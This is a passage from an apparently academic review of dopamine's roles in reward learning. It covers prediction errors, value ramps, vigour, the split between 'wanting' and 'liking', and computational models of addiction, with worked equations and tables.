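It is less clear how the same region can signal both an action error and a threat error. Greenstreet and colleagues saw responses to threat in the same mice, but their stimulation had no aversive effect, even at a higher power than they needed to change choices, whereas Menegas's mice avoided stimulation. This difference could arise if separate cells carry the two errors and the experiments activated them in different proportions. The *Anxa1* neurons may carry the action error, and neurons that express another gene, *Vglut2*, may carry the threat error, but confirming this would require stimulating each type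 on its own.

### Errors about song

Young zebra finches learn to sing by copying an adult and listening to themselves, without food or any other outside reward. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues played a burst of noise over one syllable about half the times adult birds sang it. Dopamine neurons that project to the song region of the basal ganglia fired less after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was not distorted, they fired more at the moment the noise might have come.

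This signal was an error in song quality, because the bird had sung better or worse than it expected. Unlike an action prediction error, it depends on how well the bird performs the action, not just how often. In 2018 two laboratories showed that optogenetic changes in dopamine, timed to particular versions of a syllable, could shift the syllable's pitch over days, so such a signal can guide learning as well as reflect it.

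Noise is unpleasant in itself, which could explain the dips but not easily the precise timing of the bursts. In 2025 Jonathan Kasdin, Gadagkar and colleagues avoided this problem by recording dopamine as young finches learned naturally. Dopamine rose when a bird sang a syllable in a way that was closer to its eventual adult song than its recent attempts were, and fell when the syllable was further away. The TD equation can describe this if r measures how well the song matches an internal target, so the reward in the equation need not be something the animal consumes.

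### Can errors about separate features explain the diversity?

Rachel Lee, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues used their feature-based model to explain Engelhard's recordings without giving up the reward prediction error. In it, value is a weighted sum of features of the situation, such as a cue on the left or the mouse's position. Each of N dopamine neurons receives information about only one feature xᵢ, with weight wᵢ, and calculates

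δᵢ(t) = r(t)/N + γwᵢxᵢ(t+1) − wᵢxᵢ(t).

These errors add up to the ordinary TD error. Suppose a cue on the left has a weight of 0.6 and the mouse's speed has a weight of 0. The cue excites the neuron for the cue but not the neuron for speed, while an unexpected reward excites both. Unlike a model with one shared error, this explains why the neurons in the corridor task responded differently during the run but mostly similarly at the reward.

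The model also predicts that dopamine neurons respond to the same features as the striatal region that supplies their input. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* describes visual signals in dopamine neurons that project to the dorsomedial striatum, which receives visual input from the cortex. These signals fit the prediction, but they could instead come from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that directs the eyes and head.

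In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of evidence for separate errors. Mice saw a pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. Of 40 mice, 30 learned the task. Some used both positions, while others learned to respond to a pattern on one side and chose the opposite action whenever they didn't see it there. Both strategies could be equally accurate, and a mouse's early preference for one side predicted which one it would use weeks later.

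Dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum came to respond to the pattern only when it appeared on the side that the mouse had linked with an action. When the pattern appeared on the other side, the mouse chose just as accurately, but the reward still evoked a large dopamine response. If dopamine signaled an error based on everything that predicted reward, the response to reward would have shrunk on both sides. Manipulating dopamine optogenetically also altered only the associations the mouse was using. Dopamine did not respond to the patterns on the first day, so novelty cannot explain these signals.

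Liebana and colleagues reproduced the results with a deep neural network, which learns both how to represent the patterns and how to respond to them. In the simplest deep network, the strength of an association is the product of two connection weights, and each weight changes in proportion to the error times the other weight. An association that starts slightly stronger therefore grows faster, while one whose weights are near zero hardly changes even when the error is large. This could explain how a small early bias leads to a lasting strategy, and why a large dopamine response to reward did not teach some mice to use the other pattern.

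Each of these two models predicts which neurons should respond and when, but explains only part of the diversity. Lee's equation gives every dopamine neuron a response to reward, but dopamine in the tail of the striatum hardly responds to it, and the *Anxa1* fibres in Azcorra's study showed no detectable response. The equation also does not predict a burst at a new, neutral tone, because a feature with no weight produces no error. One could add separate outcomes for threat, novelty, information and action, but with enough outcomes, almost any response would count as an error in predicting one of them.

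Predictability can limit this freedom, because a response that is an error should shrink when the animal can predict the event and return when the prediction fails, even if the event stays the same. Greenstreet's movement signal showed this pattern, as did the responses to neutral sounds in Costa's rats. In macaques, *Feature-specific prediction errors and surprise across macaque fronto-striatal circuits* reports that neurons in the cortex and striatum signalled errors about separate features, but slightly later, on average, than errors not specific to a feature. The brain may therefore also work out which feature was responsible after a general error signal, instead of relying on dopamine neurons to specify it. Silencing one region of the striatum while recording the dopamine neurons that receive its input would test Lee's model more directly. If the model is right, those neurons should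 respond less to that region's features but still respond to unexpected rewards.

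## Value, rising dopamine near a goal, and vigour

The responses described so far mostly last a second or two. Dopamine can also rise for several seconds as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, a pattern researchers call a ramp. Ramps look more like a value signal than a prediction error. Researchers therefore use them to test the TD account and to ask whether dopamine drives current behaviour as well as learning.

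### Ramps in a maze

Howe, Tierney and colleagues (2013), in *Prolonged dopamine signalling in striatum signals proximity and value of distant rewards*, trained nine rats to run through a T-shaped maze for chocolate milk, where a tone signalled which way to turn. Earlier voltammetry studies had mostly found brief bursts of dopamine in simpler tasks. In the maze, dopamine usually rose from the start of the run until the rat reached the goal. These ramps appeared in 75% of sessions in the ventromedial striatum and 42% in the dorsolateral striatum.

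Across 2,273 trials, the peak of the dopamine ramp had no correlation with how long the run took. If the ramps simply followed elapsed time, slow runs should have ended with more dopamine than fast ones. Dopamine also reached about the same peak in a longer maze, so it seemed to follow the share of the route the rat had covered. It rose higher on the way to a larger reward, and when the researchers swapped the large and small rewards, the difference reversed, sometimes within a few trials.

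A fully learned TD error should not rise towards the goal. Value does rise, because a nearer reward is discounted less. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a position one step from the goal is worth 0.9 and a position two steps away is worth 0.81. But the error on moving from the second position to the first is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81, which is zero, because the discount cancels the rise in value at every step. *Tamping Ramping* describes simple conditioning experiments in which voltammetry in the accumbens did show the bursts expected of a TD error, so the method of measurement cannot explain the discrepancy.

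### Dopamine as value

Hamid, Pettibone and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Signals the Value of Work* that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens represents value itself. Their rats chose between two options whose chances of reward changed over the session. Second-by-second changes in dopamine release followed an estimate of discounted future reward. Stimulating dopamine neurons at the start of a trial made rats begin work sooner, and stimulating them at the outcome made rats more likely to repeat their choice.

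On this reading, one signal can serve both motivation and learning. If a cue raises value from 0.3 to 0.8, the new level can set how much effort is worthwhile, and the increase of 0.5 can act as the prediction error.

Joshua Berke, whose laboratory did this work, argues that motivation and learning need different information. People and animals often work harder as a reward gets closer, even when nothing surprising happens and a pure error signal would therefore be close to zero.

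In 2019 Berke's laboratory compared dopamine release with the firing of optogenetically identified VTA neurons in the same decision-making task. Cues that signalled a coming reward increased both firing and release. But release in the accumbens core also followed the rats' changing expectations of reward, without a matching change in firing. The researchers concluded that bursts of firing promote learning across many regions, while local control of release in the striatum drives motivation. The striatum's acetylcholine cells could provide this control.

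### How an error can ramp

A ramp can be consistent with a TD error. In 2014 Samuel Gershman pointed out that the error rises towards the goal if value increases steeply enough. The table gives the TD errors for three possible value curves over the last five positions of a route, using a discount factor of 0.9.

| Shape of the value curve | Value at successive positions | Error at each of the four steps |
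|---|---|---|
| Matches the discount factor | 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.90, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Straight line | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.16, 0.14, 0.12, 0.10 |
| Doubles at each step | 0.06, 0.13, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 |

Only the last curve produces a ramp. Researchers cannot observe an animal's value curve directly, so they cannot tell from an ordinary run to a goal whether dopamine represents value or its rate of change.

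### Teleporting mice

Kim, Malik and colleagues, in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales* (2019; published in *Cell* in 2020), distinguished between the two possibilities by changing how value rose. Mice stood on a wheel in front of screens that showed a corridor. The scene moved at a constant speed whether or not the mouse ran, and the mouse received a drop of water at the end. After training, activity in the dopamine fibres of the ventral striatum ramped up over three or four seconds.

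On some trials, the researchers teleported the mouse, making the scene jump forward, or they stopped the scene or changed its speed.

| Change to the scene | If dopamine is value | If dopamine is a TD error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short or long jump to the same place | Step up to the same level after both | Brief burst, larger for the longer jump | Bursts 1.35 and 2.25 times as high as the normal ramp |
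| Five-second pause | Stays level | Falls to baseline | Fell to baseline, with a burst when movement resumed |
| Half or double speed | Same peak at the goal | Lower peak when slow, higher when fast | Lower when slow, higher when fast |

All three results fit the TD error. The pause is the weakest test, because a mouse that thought the trial had been cancelled would also lower its estimate of value. The teleport responses are harder to explain as a value signal, because value should be highest at the goal, yet dopamine was higher just after a jump to a place short of it. Surprise at the sudden change of scene cannot fully explain the bursts either, since mice without reward training did not show them and larger rewards made them larger.

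The researchers also tested equal jumps from three starting points. The bursts were larger when the jumps started closer to the goal, which suggests that value rose more steeply there, as the theory requires. A TD model fitted the data from the altered trials better than a value model did, but the two models did equally well on ordinary trials.

Kim and colleagues also recorded from 19 optogenetically identified VTA dopamine neurons in four mice. Average firing rose by about 1.9 spikes per second during the approach, although some neurons ramped down. Most neurons responded to teleports, whether their firing ramped up or down. A fluorescent sensor showed similar results for dopamine release. A bar moving down a screen towards the position that brought water also produced ramps, so they did not depend on navigation.

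These recordings weaken the case for a split between firing and release. Calcium indicators respond slowly, so they exaggerate gradual changes and blunt brief bursts. A modest rise in firing can therefore look like a large ramp. Kim and colleagues argue that the firing Berke's laboratory recorded can also explain its second-by-second dopamine signals, once one allows for slow sensors. They accept that a discrepancy remains over minutes, though a non-linear relation between firing and release might account for it. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* also found ramps in the midbrain cells of mice that controlled their own progress along a virtual corridor. Steeper ramps preceded more accurate performance, as one would expect if ramps act as a teaching signal.

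The maze results are still some evidence that dopamine signals value. When Howe's rats paused during a run, dopamine stayed high or dipped only slightly, and its peak was no higher in rats that took less time. A TD error should have fallen during the pause, as dopamine did when Kim's team stopped the virtual corridor. It may matter that the rats controlled their own movement while the mice did not control the scene, but nobody has shown why this would reverse the result. The strongest evidence against the value interpretation comes from teleports, which are impossible in a real maze, so it was gathered in a more artificial setting than the evidence for value.

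### Why learning does not remove the ramp

A steep value curve explains the shape of a dopamine ramp but not why the ramp persists as learning continues. Each positive error should raise the value of the position before it, until the curve matches the discount factor and the errors disappear.

Dopamine may rise near a goal because the animal is uncertain about its position. It is more certain of where it has just been than of where it is going, because it has since seen more of its surroundings. Under some assumptions, accurate learning then requires prediction errors that ramp up. Uchida and Gershman's groups tested this idea by darkening the virtual corridor as mice moved along it, and dopamine rose and then fell instead of rising all the way. However, Campbell and colleagues' experiments stimulating D1 neurons suggest that the circuit subtracts a slightly delayed copy of a single value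 signal. If so, the earlier value should be no more certain than the later one.

Errors would also persist if the brain gradually forgot its stored values, because each run would have to restore what had faded.

### Inferred values as a teacher

A 2026 theory explains the lasting errors with two learning systems. A model-based system quickly infers the value of a position from the distance to the goal and the reward last found there. A slower TD system stores values for later use. If V_I is the inferred value and V_S the stored value, the error is

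δ(t) = r(t) + γ[kV_I(t+1) + (1 − k)V_S(t+1)] − V_S(t),

where k sets the weight of the inferred value. The last term contains only the stored value, because that is the estimate the error has to correct. In simulations, stored values became accurate faster with this rule than with ordinary TD learning. When inferred values also entered the last term, learning was slower than with ordinary TD learning.

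Suppose the inferred values are correct and every stored value is a fraction c of the correct one. Before the reward arrives, the error simplifies to

δ(t) = k(1 − c)V(t).

The error therefore has the same rising shape as value. With k at 0.5, the error is half of value when the stored values are zero, and a tenth of value when the stored values have reached 80% of their correct size. It disappears only when the slow system has finished learning, which may be long after the animal has learned to run straight to the goal.

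Several experiments fit this description. Akash Guru and colleagues (2020) recorded dopamine while mice ran between a large reward and a small one at opposite ends of a track. Dopamine ramps appeared within a few runs, faded over long training and returned when the rewards changed places. In a more complex maze, Timothy Krausz and colleagues (2023) found that a reward increased the ramp on the rat's next visit to the same goal, even if the rat came by another route. Simple TD learning would have updated only the value of the route the rat had used.

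*Dynamic mesolimbic dopamine signaling during action sequence learning and expectation violation* reports a similar decline in rats that earned food with a sequence of actions. After overtraining, dopamine no longer rose during the sequence, although the rats still performed it. The rise returned when the food was unexpectedly larger, but not when only its taste changed. A well-practised animal can therefore keep working without a prolonged rise in dopamine.

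### The gap between rewards

*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* offers a different explanation, based on the model in which animals learn causes by looking back from rewards (ANCCR). Mice heard an eight-second tone and received sugar water one second after it ended. The tone's pitch either stayed the same or changed steadily, indicating how near the reward was. The average gap before the next tone was either 8 or 55 seconds.

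Dopamine ramped only when the pitch changed and the gap was short. The ramp appeared on the first day after a switch from long to short gaps. In a second group of nine mice, trained in a different order, it disappeared on the first day of long gaps. Another nine mice ran along a virtual corridor and also showed ramps only with short gaps, although the change took longer. Across trials, the ramp after the tone tended to be weaker when the gap before it was longer.

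In ANCCR, the memory trace of a cue should fade faster when rewards are frequent, because the animal then has less of the past to search for causes. In their simulations, the researchers set the time constant of the trace to a fifth of the average time between rewards, which gives 3.4 seconds for the short gaps and 12.8 seconds for the long ones. The table shows, for two parts of the tone, how much of the trace remains when the reward arrives.

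| Time constant | Sound 8 seconds before reward | Sound 1 second before reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 seconds | 10% | 75% | 7.8 |
| 12.8 seconds | 54% | 92% | 1.7 |

With short gaps, the last part of the tone therefore looks like a much stronger cause than the first part, and dopamine rises across the tone. The difference between the parts is smaller with long gaps.

The effect of the gaps between trials may explain why classical conditioning experiments rarely found ramps while maze experiments did. Rats in mazes usually start their next run soon after the last, and the changing view shows their progress. But a reviewer of *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* objected that when the gaps were long, the larger burst at the start of the tone could have hidden a ramp. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot rule this out.

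The value and TD accounts can accommodate the result if the discount factor depends on the gap. Short gaps would have to make discounting steeper if dopamine is value, but shallower in one TD model of ramps. The ramps also had no clear effect on behaviour. Mice licked at similar rates and reached similar running speeds before the reward with and without ramps, which counts against the idea that a ramp directly increases effort.

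The two newer accounts make different predictions:

| Test | Inferred values train stored values | ANCCR | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the gap between trials | No change predicted without a further assumption | Ramp with short gaps only | Ramp with short gaps only |
| Keep training with the same rewards and gaps | Ramp fades | Ramp stays | Faded on a track, stayed for eight days with tones |
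| Block the input that carries inferred value | Ramp disappears | No specific prediction | Untested |

Neither account explains every result. The inferred-value theory has difficulty explaining why a ramp appears in already trained mice just because trials come closer together. ANCCR has difficulty explaining why ramps fade while the gaps stay short, unless the trace lengthens as the animal comes to see the environment as stable. A useful experiment would be to train mice on a track with short gaps until the ramp fades, then swap the rewards without changing the gaps. The inferred-value theory predicts that the ramp will return, as it did in Guru's experiment, and a change in the gaps could not explain its return.

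### How fast should an animal act?

Animals choose how fast to act as well as what to do. Yael Niv, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed in 2007 that the best speed, or vigour, depends on how much reward an animal gives up by being slow. If an action takes time t, hurrying costs effort C/t, where C is larger for harder actions. Every second spent on the action also delays later rewards. If the average reward rate is R, this opportunity cost is Rt. The total cost is

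K(t) = C/t + Rt.

At the minimum, the slope is zero:

−C/t² + R = 0, so t = √(C/R).

With C = 4 and R = 1, the best time is 2 seconds. If R rises to 4, the best time falls to 1 second. Acting in 2 seconds would then carry a penalty of 2 for effort and 8 for lost time, a total of 10, while acting in 1 second carries a penalty of 4 for each, a total of 8.

The formula applies to every action, whatever its own reward. If R quadruples, an animal should do everything in half the time. This could explain why hunger makes animals more active in general, since hunger makes the food they earn worth more.

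Niv and colleagues suggested that tonic dopamine represents the average reward rate, R. An animal with too little dopamine would then act as if it lost little reward by waiting, and would move slowly even if it knew which action was best. Phasic dopamine could still carry the prediction error.

### Effort experiments

John Salamone and colleagues had already shown that dopamine affects how much work rats will do for food. In one task, hungry rats could press a lever for food they liked or eat ordinary laboratory chow from the floor. They normally pressed the lever for most of their food. After the researchers blocked dopamine receptors or depleted dopamine in the accumbens, the rats pressed less and ate more chow, so they had not lost their appetite.

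In a maze version, rats had to climb a barrier to reach the arm with more food. Rats with little accumbens dopamine more often chose the easier arm. But they could evidently still tell the amounts apart and climb the barrier, since they preferred the larger amount when there was no barrier and climbed when the other arm was empty.

Dopamine depletion had little effect when a single press earned a pellet, but a severe effect when a pellet required dozens of presses. The vigour formula can explain part of this difference, because slowing every press by the same factor adds much more time when a pellet requires 64 presses than when it requires one.

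The vigour model does not easily explain the switch to chow. At the best speed, the total cost of each press is 2√(CR), so if low dopamine signals a lower R, this cost should fall. With C = 4, a drop in R from 1 to 0.25 lengthens the best time per press from 2 to 4 seconds but lowers the cost from 4 to 2. The rat should therefore press more slowly but keep working for the better food. The switch fits better with the opponent models described earlier, in which low dopamine gives an action's costs more weight relative to its benefits.

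### Does tonic dopamine follow the reward rate?

Hamid and colleagues used microdialysis to test Niv's theory in rats. Dopamine in the accumbens rose and fell from minute to minute with both the reward rate and the rats' vigour. This agrees with the theory, but a correlation cannot show whether dopamine made the rats faster or their activity raised dopamine.

In the 2019 experiments by Berke's laboratory, dopamine release in the accumbens core and part of the prefrontal cortex rose and fell with the reward rate, but release in the accumbens shell did not. The average firing rate of VTA dopamine neurons did not change with the reward rate either. One might expect a signal that sets the speed of all actions to reach more of the striatum. It is also unclear what raises dopamine release over minutes if firing does not change.

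Microdialysis is also too slow to separate the background dopamine level from the bursts, and more frequent rewards produce more bursts, though not necessarily larger ones. *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions* found that rewards evoked larger bursts in the dorsomedial striatum when the reward rate was low, as expected if the bursts signal prediction errors. A rise in average dopamine could therefore reflect a separate tonic signal, a change in the number and size of bursts, or both.

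Brief stimulation of dopamine neurons made Hamid's rats start work sooner, but Niv's theory concerns a background dopamine level that changes over minutes. A more direct test would raise that level while keeping the rewards and dopamine bursts the same. If the background level represents the reward rate, easy and difficult actions should speed up by the same proportion, including actions that earn no reward.

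## Wanting and liking

Salamone's rats worked less for the food they preferred when they had little dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, although they still chose it when it took no extra effort. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, explain results like this by separating the pull of a reward from the pleasure it gives. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) divides reward into "liking", the pleasure reaction to a reward; "wanting", or incentive salience, the pull that makes a reward or its cue attractive; and learning, which supplies the associations and predictions. The quotation marks distinguish the first two from conscious pleasure and desire, which need not accompany them.

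Berridge and Robinson (1998) argued in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* that dopamine is responsible for "wanting" but not for "liking" or for learning about rewards. The optogenetic experiments described earlier count against the claim about learning, but the claim about pleasure has held up much better.

### Measuring the components

Researchers measure "liking" by passing a solution through a thin tube into a rat's mouth and filming its reactions. Sweet tastes make rats lick their lips and paws, while bitter ones make them gape and shake their heads. Human infants and apes make similar faces. The rat does not have to approach or work for anything, so a lack of motivation cannot lower its score. The reactions may still be a poor guide to feeling, since rats continue to make them after surgeons disconnect the forebrain from the brainstem. In intact rats, however, the reactions change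 with bodily need and learned aversions, so they are more than fixed reflexes.

Researchers measure "wanting" by how readily an animal approaches a reward or its cue, or works for the reward. In Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, a rat learns separately that a sound predicts sugar and that pressing a lever earns sugar. The experimenters then stop delivering sugar and play the sound while the rat has access to the lever. The rat receives no reward that could teach it anything new, so extra presses during the sound show how much the cue increases wanting. Learning is the hardest of the three to isolate, as the drug and lesion experiments showed.

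### Pleasure reactions without dopamine

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments on rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the accumbens and dorsal striatum. The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they reacted normally to sugar water in the mouth. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their positive reactions. The rats also learned to dislike a sweet taste after aversion training, so at least some learning about tastes survives with very little dopamine.

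Richard Palmiter's laboratory at the University of Washington ran similar tests on mice that cannot make dopamine. The mice drank little once their l-DOPA treatment had worn off, but still preferred sweetened water to plain water. In 2005 the laboratory trained such mice to find food in a T-shaped maze, using caffeine to make them active without dopamine. When l-DOPA later restored their dopamine, the mice showed they had learned where the food was. This is evidence that dopamine is not necessary for all reward learning. But the mice needed regular l-DOPA to stay alive, so dopamine may have helped store the memory after training.

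Raising dopamine increases the pursuit of rewards but has little effect on pleasure reactions. In 2003 Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues tested mutant mice with about 70% more dopamine between their cells than normal. The mice ran to a sweet reward more directly, but their facial reactions to sugar were no more positive. In 2000 Cindy Wyvell and Berridge injected amphetamine into the accumbens of rats that had already learned about a sugar cue. The rats pressed a lever more when the cue appeared, even though no sugar came. Better learning cannot explain this increase, because the training was already over.

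The 2025 review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* accepts that drugs can separate wanting from liking in people too, but regards this as unusual and often due to artificial interference with dopamine. On this view, wanting ordinarily depends on how rewarding something is. The two positions are compatible, because drug effects can show that two processes have different mechanisms even if they usually rise and fall together.

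### Opioid hotspots

If dopamine does not produce "liking", some other system must. In 2005 Peciña and Berridge injected a drug that activates opioid receptors into different parts of the accumbens shell in rats. The drug increased the rats' positive reactions to sugar at sites within roughly a cubic millimetre near the front of the shell, but elsewhere in the shell it made them eat more without increasing these reactions. Opioid stimulation can therefore increase "wanting" across a wide area but "liking" only in a small one.

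Berridge and colleagues call these small areas hedonic hotspots, and have found another in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens. Damage there can make rats react to sugar as if it were bitter. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson conclude that "wanting" depends on large, robust systems and "liking" on smaller, more fragile ones. Nearly all of this evidence concerns sweet tastes, so it is less certain that other pleasures depend on the same areas.

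### A cue for salt

The best-known test of whether "wanting" requires relearning is Mike Robinson and Berridge's *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), which trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever, accompanied by a sound, predicted a squirt into the mouth of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. Another lever with a different sound predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The squirts came regardless of what the rats did. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

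After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the signals of severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the rats saw the levers again without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, they approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They also pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the injections had not simply made them more active or more attracted to metal objects.

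More than 80% of the rats also licked their lips or paws near the end of the salt lever's presentations, as if something pleasant were in their mouths. They did not taste the salt again until later that day, when they reacted to it with 40 times as many positive movements as before. Tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive. Five days after the test, when their sodium levels had returned to normal, the lever had lost most of its attraction.

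### Why a stored value is not enough

A simple TD learner cannot produce this behaviour. Suppose training leaves the salt lever with a value of −1. The injections change the rat's body, but the rat experiences neither the lever nor the salt overnight, so no prediction error occurs and the value is still −1 when the lever reappears. If the salt is now worth +1 and the learning rate is 0.3, the value rises to −0.4 after one pleasant taste and 0.02 after two, but the rats approached the lever before their first. Storing a separate value for the salt-deprived state would not help either, because the rats had never been in that state.

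Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed that bodily state changes the value of a cue at the moment the cue appears. In their model, the cue's motivational value is

Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁),

where rₜ is the reward associated with the cue, V is the learned value of what follows, and κ (kappa) represents the current need for that particular reward. If the animal is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and the model gives the ordinary TD value.

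The function r̃ takes one of two forms. In the first, r̃ = κr, so hunger makes a food cue more attractive and fullness makes it less so. But multiplying by a positive κ cannot turn a bad outcome into a good one. If salt is worth −1.3 and κ rises to 5, r̃ is −6.5, and the rat should avoid the cue even more. Zhang and colleagues therefore use r̃ = r + log κ for reversals. With a natural logarithm, the same numbers give −1.3 + 1.6, or about +0.3, and the cue becomes attractive.

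Recordings support the idea that the change happens before any action. Neurons in the ventral pallidum normally fired strongly to a tone that predicted sugar but not to one that predicted intense salt. In rats deprived of salt for the first time, they fired as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone, before the rats had tasted salt again. A tone has no location to approach, so the firing could not have been a response to the rat's own approach.

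### Does model-based learning explain it?

The κ model works only if the brain knows which cue the change in κ applies to. Salt deprivation changed the rats' attraction to the salt lever but not to the sugar lever, so they must have learned which outcome each lever predicted, as well as how good or bad that outcome was. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that this makes the behaviour model-based. Their agreement is notable because Dayan helped to develop the TD account of dopamine, which Berridge had criticised. In their view, the κ equation describes the result but does not explain how the brain computes it.

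However, an ordinary model-based learner would also fail if it relied on its memories of the salt, which were all bad. It has to work out what the salt would be worth now. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a learner whose rewards depend on how far the body is from its ideal state. In the simplest version, reward is the reduction in this distance. If a rat is 4 units short of salt and a squirt supplies 3, the distance falls from 4 to 1 and the reward is 3. If the rat is already at the ideal level, the same squirt moves it 3 units away and the reward is −3. A rat that knows salt is coming could calculate this without tasting it, provided that its brain treats a salty taste as a sign of salt entering the body, which it may have evolved to do.

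This kind of model-based learning may be quite primitive. Dayan and Berridge cite an experiment in which rats without a neocortex still changed their response to learned cues when they needed salt. They suggest that the cue could simply activate some of the brain's representation of the salty taste, which is then processed by the same circuits as the taste of real salt. But in some earlier experiments, rats had to taste salt while deprived of it before they would perform a learned action to get it. Salt-deprived rats may therefore be attracted to a cue before they know that salt is worth working for.

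The evidence that dopamine causes the change is weaker than the behavioural result. When separate rats met the salt lever while deprived, Fos, a marker of recent activity, rose in the VTA and accumbens, but Fos does not measure how much dopamine a region received. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. *Physiological state gates acquisition and expression of mesolimbic reward prediction signals* (Cone, Fortin and colleagues, 2016) measured accumbens dopamine directly. Salt deprivation immediately changed the dopamine response to salt, but a response to the cue developed only after the rats had experienced the salt while deprived. The salt experiment is evidence against a purely stored value, but it does not establish that a burst of accumbens dopamine made the lever attractive.

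### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

When a lever signals that food is about to drop into a dish, some rats approach the lever and gnaw it, while others go to the dish. Researchers call the first group sign-trackers and the second goal-trackers. Both have learned that the lever predicts food, but the lever itself attracts only the sign-trackers.

In 2011 Shelly Flagel, Huda Akil and colleagues used voltammetry to measure dopamine in the accumbens core of rats they had bred to sign-track or goal-track. As the sign-trackers learned, their dopamine response moved from the food to the lever, as in the classic recordings. In goal-trackers it did not, although they learned just as reliably. Blocking dopamine receptors with a drug during training prevented rats from learning to sign-track. The drug also reduced goal-tracking while it was active, but the goal-trackers performed normally once it had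 worn off, so they had evidently learned in spite of it.

These results fit the view that dopamine makes a cue attractive and that an animal can learn to predict food without dopamine. But a TD error may still explain the difference if the two groups learn the values of different things. A goal-tracker often checks the dish between trials and finds it empty, which could keep the dish from becoming a reliable predictor of food. In 2018 Matthew Roesch and colleagues tested a model based on this idea by changing the gap between trials. With longer gaps, rats sign-tracked more and released more dopamine when the lever appeared. Their dopamine also still rose when the food arrived, even after learning, whereas with shorter gaps it followed the usual prediction-error pattern. Sign-tracking therefore depends on the training schedule as well as the type of rat.

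### Approaching at a cost

A Pavlovian response can persist when it is harmful, because the cue triggers it regardless of its consequences. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams lit a key before giving pigeons food, but withheld the food if the pigeon pecked the key. The pigeons kept pecking on many trials, although they would have received more food by not pecking. In a 1986 experiment by Wayne Hershberger, a food cup moved away from chicks at twice the speed of their approach and came closer if they retreated. The chicks kept chasing it.

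People show a milder version of this bias. In 2012 Marc Guitart-Masip and colleagues used a task in which some pictures required a button press and others required the person to do nothing. People found it harder to learn to do nothing for a reward than to press for one. With punishments the difference reversed, and they found it harder to learn to press to avoid a loss than to avoid it by doing nothing. A simple model adds the value of the picture to the tendency to act:

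W(act) = Q(act) + πV,

where Q is the learned value of the action and π is the strength of the Pavlovian bias. Suppose acting has a learned value of 0.2 and waiting 0.5, while the picture is worth 0.8. With π at 0.5, the score for acting rises to 0.6, and the person presses even though waiting pays better.

In the later drug experiment by the same group, l-DOPA reduced the effect of reward and punishment on learning to act, which shows that more dopamine does not always strengthen the Pavlovian bias. If it did, l-DOPA should have made the task harder. The drug may have improved control by the prefrontal cortex more than it increased the influence of the pictures.

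### What self-stimulation shows

Olds and Milner's self-stimulating rats led many people to speak of pleasure centres, although the experiment could not separate "wanting" from "liking". In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested electrodes that made rats eat when the current was on. If the current made food taste better, the rats should have reacted more positively to sugar, but they did not, and they sometimes showed more signs of disgust.

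Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in human patients from the 1950s. One man, known as B-19, pressed a button to stimulate his own brain up to 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the researchers took it away. Berridge has suggested that such patients may have felt an intense desire to press again without much pleasure. But Heath described B-19 as almost overwhelmed by euphoria, so this case does not clearly separate wanting from liking. Heath was also trying to change B-19's homosexuality, which makes the work ethically indefensible and the reports hard to trust.

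In another of Heath's patients, pressing was more clearly separate from pleasure. He most often chose a button that made him irritable, not the ones that felt best. He said that the stimulation almost brought back a memory, and that he kept pressing to recover it. Pleasure did not drive his pressing, but curiosity explains it at least as well as incentive salience does.

### Two accounts of addiction

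Incentive sensitisation, which Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993, applies the distinction between "wanting" and "liking" to addiction. Repeated, intermittent use of a drug makes a vulnerable person's dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its cues. The change can last for years and makes the person "want" the drug more, whether or not they enjoy it more. Because cues trigger the reaction, a person can relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

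David Redish proposed a different explanation in 2004. He suggested that addictive drugs add a burst D that the brain cannot predict away, so that the error becomes

δ(t) = max[r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t) + D, D].

The error can never fall below D, however much the user expects the drug. If D is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, every dose raises the value of taking the drug by at least 0.05. That value grows without limit, so it eventually exceeds the value of any alternative.

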